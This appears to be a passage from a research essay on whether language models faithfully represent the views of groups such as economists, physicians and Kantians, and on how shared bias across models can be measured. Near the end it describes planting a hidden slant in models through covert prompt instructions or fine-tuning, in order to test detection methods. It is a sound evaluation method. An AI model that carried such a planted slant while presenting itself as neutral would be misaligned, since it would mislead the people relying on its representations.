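Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about simulated philosophers. They had GPT-3.5 play each of the 535 respondents to an existing survey, in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements, such as "Electrons exist", concerned scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is.

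Averaged over the statements, the mean ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model also reproduced the physicists' somewhat greater realism. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the two populations hold similar views on average.

Their data show the same loss of variety that Shi and Haupt found. People's ratings had a larger standard deviation than the simulated ones, by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings were often spread across the scale or piled up at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. If half of a group rates a statement 20 and the other half 80, a model that answers 50 for everyone matches the group's average but no one's actual rating. The simulated people were also more consistent than the real ones in favouring either realism or its main rival.

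The prompts for philosophers named each one's position in the debate, which makes them closer to a Kantian persona prompt than Shi and Haupt's profiles are. The result is mildly encouraging for a researcher who wants only a view's average position. But because the study used only one model, we can't tell how much of the 8.9 points is a shared bias and how much comes from OpenAI's influence. The researchers chose a model released before the survey's results, so that it could not have memorised them, and this precaution is worth copying.

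### Economists and the American public

Comparing many models with an outside reference can separate the two kinds of error, as *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) shows for economics. The study used 45,983 answers from leading economists to 885 propositions about policy and markets. Fifteen models from five developers answered the same propositions in the role of expert academic economists.

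Some errors were common to nearly all the models. Of the economists' answers that expressed an opinion, 16% were "strongly agree", compared with 0.1% of the models' answers. Thirteen of the 15 models also agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favour intervention. Other errors were specific to particular models. The economists chose "disagree" 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each chose it about 16% of the time, but Grok 4.1 chose it 44% of the time. Comparing the models only with one another would have revealed Grok's frequent disagreement, but not that the models chose "strongly agree" too rarely.

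The models' errors were larger where the economists disagreed. This partly reflects the measure, which counts distance from the economists' most common answer. When opinion is split, only 40% of economists may give that answer, so most economists would differ from it too. Individual economists gave the most common answer 52% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. A model can give a group's most common answer more often than a typical member does and still represent minority views poorly.

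*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found a related problem when it compared personas played by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 US General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The personas' attitudes were more tightly linked, so one attitude predicted the rest better than it would in a real person. The demographic traits in the prompts also accounted for much more of this structure in the models than in people. A model told only that someone is a Kantian might likewise supply opinions on tax or immigration that real Kantians do not share.

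### Errors in opposite directions

The models in these studies mostly erred in the same direction. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, found a case where the direction depended on where the model came from. They told six models that they had just hired a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire about the candidate. The table shows how much more emotional the models rated women than men, in standard deviations. The bottom row shows the difference when people in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong describe themselves.

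| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (US) | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 (US) | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (US) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average of the six | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
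| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In Chinese, the average of the six models is within 0.06 of the human figure, but the individual errors range from −0.54 to +0.87. The estimated shared bias is close to zero only because large errors cancel. Comparing American and East Asian models would show the disagreement without a survey, but the survey is needed to show that, in Chinese, all three American models are above the human figure and all three East Asian models are below it.

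Whether these are errors depends on what the models should have said. The people described themselves, while the models judged a stranger about whom they knew one fact. A model that rates men and women alike may be avoiding stereotypes about a candidate, which many employers would want. Also, the figure for Chinese comes from Hong Kong because the human data did not cover mainland China. Choi and colleagues treat the comparison as one of size, not as proof that a model is wrong. An outside reference for a represented view should come from people who answered the same question as the models.

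### The physicians

The best evidence against a general loss of variety comes from medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which two treatments are medically reasonable but serve different values. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Twenty-five American physicians each chose once per case, and 12 models each chose ten times per case. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each physician and model gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

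They then measured the average distance between two physicians' priorities and between two models' priorities, where 0 means identical priorities. It was 0.114 for physicians and 0.100 for models, and the difference was not significant. With so few physicians and models, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval extends to models being less than half as diverse as physicians. But any bias from chance probably exaggerates the physicians' diversity relative to the models', because each physician answered each case only once, and random variation in those answers will have made physicians look more different from one another than they are.

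Each model alone showed almost no variety. Eleven of the 12 usually gave the same answer every time they were given the same case, even though the physicians were closely divided on about half of the cases. The study is therefore compatible with Shi and Haupt's, which found that one model asked to play many different people makes them too similar. Chandak and colleagues compared different models, all playing an experienced physician, and could not show that they differ from one another less than physicians do. Several models may therefore cover a range of opinion that no single model covers, at least on questions where developers have not all trained their models towards the same answer.

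Comparing the models with the physicians also showed which models were unusual. The physicians gave autonomy 44% of the total weight, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 gave it between 6% and 13%. The exact weights are not very reliable. When other physicians relabelled which values each treatment served, the top value changed for half of the models. However, the ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same.

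### Adherents who disagree

A survey of Kantians or Confucians will probably show as much disagreement as the survey of physicians, and an average may then describe nobody's view. Chandak and colleagues' method avoids treating the average as the only right answer. They measured how far each physician's priorities were from the pooled priorities of the others, then checked whether each model was further away than 95% of the physicians. Eight of the 12 models did not exceed that threshold.

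A researcher could do the same with 50 Confucian scholars. If a model's answer is further from the scholars' average than nearly all of their own answers, it is hard to defend as an ordinary reading of Confucianism.

A model inside the range may still be leaking values, because its training can determine which reading it picks. Suppose the scholars' answers are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and four models all answer between 50 and 60. Each answer is defensible, but if the models had picked readings independently and at random, the chance of all four landing in that top quarter would be only 1 in 256. The survey shows that the panel as a whole leans towards one side of the tradition.

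The researcher must also decide who counts as an adherent. Kantians recruited through animal ethics journals will give animals more weight than Kantians who work on contract law, so this choice directly affects the estimated shared bias.

Researchers cannot survey future generations or wild animals, so they have to use substitutes, and they can use each one to answer only a narrower question.

### Texts by recognised advocates

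Animal protection organisations have published many positions on behalf of animals, and philosophers have done the same for future generations. A researcher could collect specific claims from these texts, ask models to speak for animals or future generations on the same issues, and count how often the models agree with the claims.

This can show whether a model reproduces what recognised advocates argue. The advocates may still be wrong about what animals need, and animals had no say in choosing them. Experiments on what animals seek out or avoid can settle some narrower questions, such as whether hens want somewhere to nest, but not how to weigh a hen's interests against a farmer's.

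The texts may also contain the bias the researcher is looking for. If models exaggerate the case for reducing wild animal suffering because they learned it from a small group of English-language authors, comparing them with those authors will show close agreement and an estimated shared bias of zero. Including advocates from other traditions, and advocates who oppose interfering in nature, makes the check more demanding.

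Models may also have memorised well-known texts. Gürdal and Torul found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale for propositions newer than its training data, while Claude 3 Haiku's did not. Texts published after the models' training are therefore a better test of whether a model can apply an advocate's position to something new.

### The ideological Turing test

Adherents of a view can also judge the models' texts instead of supplying answers. In an ideological Turing test, someone argues for a view they reject, and people who hold it judge the result without knowing who wrote it. Econlib describes a forerunner from 1972, in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements that a typical member of each side would endorse. Both sides rejected statements of their own view more often when opponents had written them.

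Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into a measurement. Their 600 writers came from both sides of British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each gave three reasons that a person on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Other participants rated how much they agreed with the reasons. A writer passes if the other side agrees with the imitation at least as much as with reasons from its real members. The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics.

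A researcher could test a panel by having each model write reasons as a Kantian would, mixing these with reasons written by real Kantians, and asking Kantians to rate them all. If every model scores below the real Kantians, the models share a failure, but if only one does, the failure is more likely specific to that model.

A text may pass because it is vague, since adherents may agree more with a vague reason, such as that persons have dignity, than with a real Kantian's controversial one. A text may also pass while leaving out what matters most to adherents, because they can still agree with every sentence in it. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests*, an online essay, proposes a stricter version of the test that forbids leaving out relevant information and requires the writer to withstand long questioning by experts. For value leakage, raters could also mark each claim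 they would not make themselves. In the running example, this would show whether Kantians reject a claim about duties to wild animals that every model has added.

Some raters may mark a text down because they suspect a model wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, people distinguished human justifications for choices from those of language models more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Giving all the texts the same length and style would make the models' texts harder to identify.

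Absent parties such as deer can't tell us whether a model represents them correctly. Vegans can judge whether a model argues as vegans do, but that only tests how well it represents people who care about animals.

### Planting a known slant

A researcher can also test the comparison by giving a model a slant of known size and checking whether the comparison detects it. This doesn't require adherents, so it also works for slants concerning animals and future people.

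The quickest way to give a model a slant on purpose is to add a hidden instruction. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) contains prompts that tell a model to answer only from its assigned ideology and never to compromise. But a prompt may produce a more obvious slant than training does, and experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that it can leave the model's own view largely unchanged. Further training imitates value leakage more closely. Waight and colleagues did something close to this when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media and measured how its answers changed.

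For the wild animal question, the researcher could train several copies of an open model to raise the weight they give to animals by 5, 10 or 20 points, whichever view they represent. One more copy would receive the same amount of training on unrelated text, to show how often the test gives a false positive. The people who analyse the answers should not know which copy is which. With 30 runs per model and a standard deviation of 10 points, a significance test at the 5% level should detect a 5-point slant about half of the time and a 10-point slant about 97% of the time. If the detection rates are much lower, something in the prompts or the scoring is masking the slant.

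Researchers can measure how well a panel comparison and an outside reference detect a shared bias by deliberately adding the same bias to every model. If each model's Kantian answer rises by 20 points, the differences between the models should not change, but their average should move 20 points further above the surveyed Kantians' answers. If the change doesn't show up against a reference, that reference is too crude to detect a naturally occurring shared bias of that size.

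Chandak and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, using 500 simulated decision-makers whose priorities they had set in advance. The method's estimates were on average 0.013 away from the true priorities, compared with a typical distance of 0.100 between two models. But they had adjusted one setting to fit these same simulated cases, so the method may be less accurate on new ones.

Detecting planted slants shows how sensitive a test is to similar slants. A slant trained in deliberately may be more uniform than one that arises as a side effect, which might appear only in Chinese or only when the prompt mentions farming. Even a test that reliably detects an added 20 points cannot show whether the original model's answers on behalf of the deer were right.
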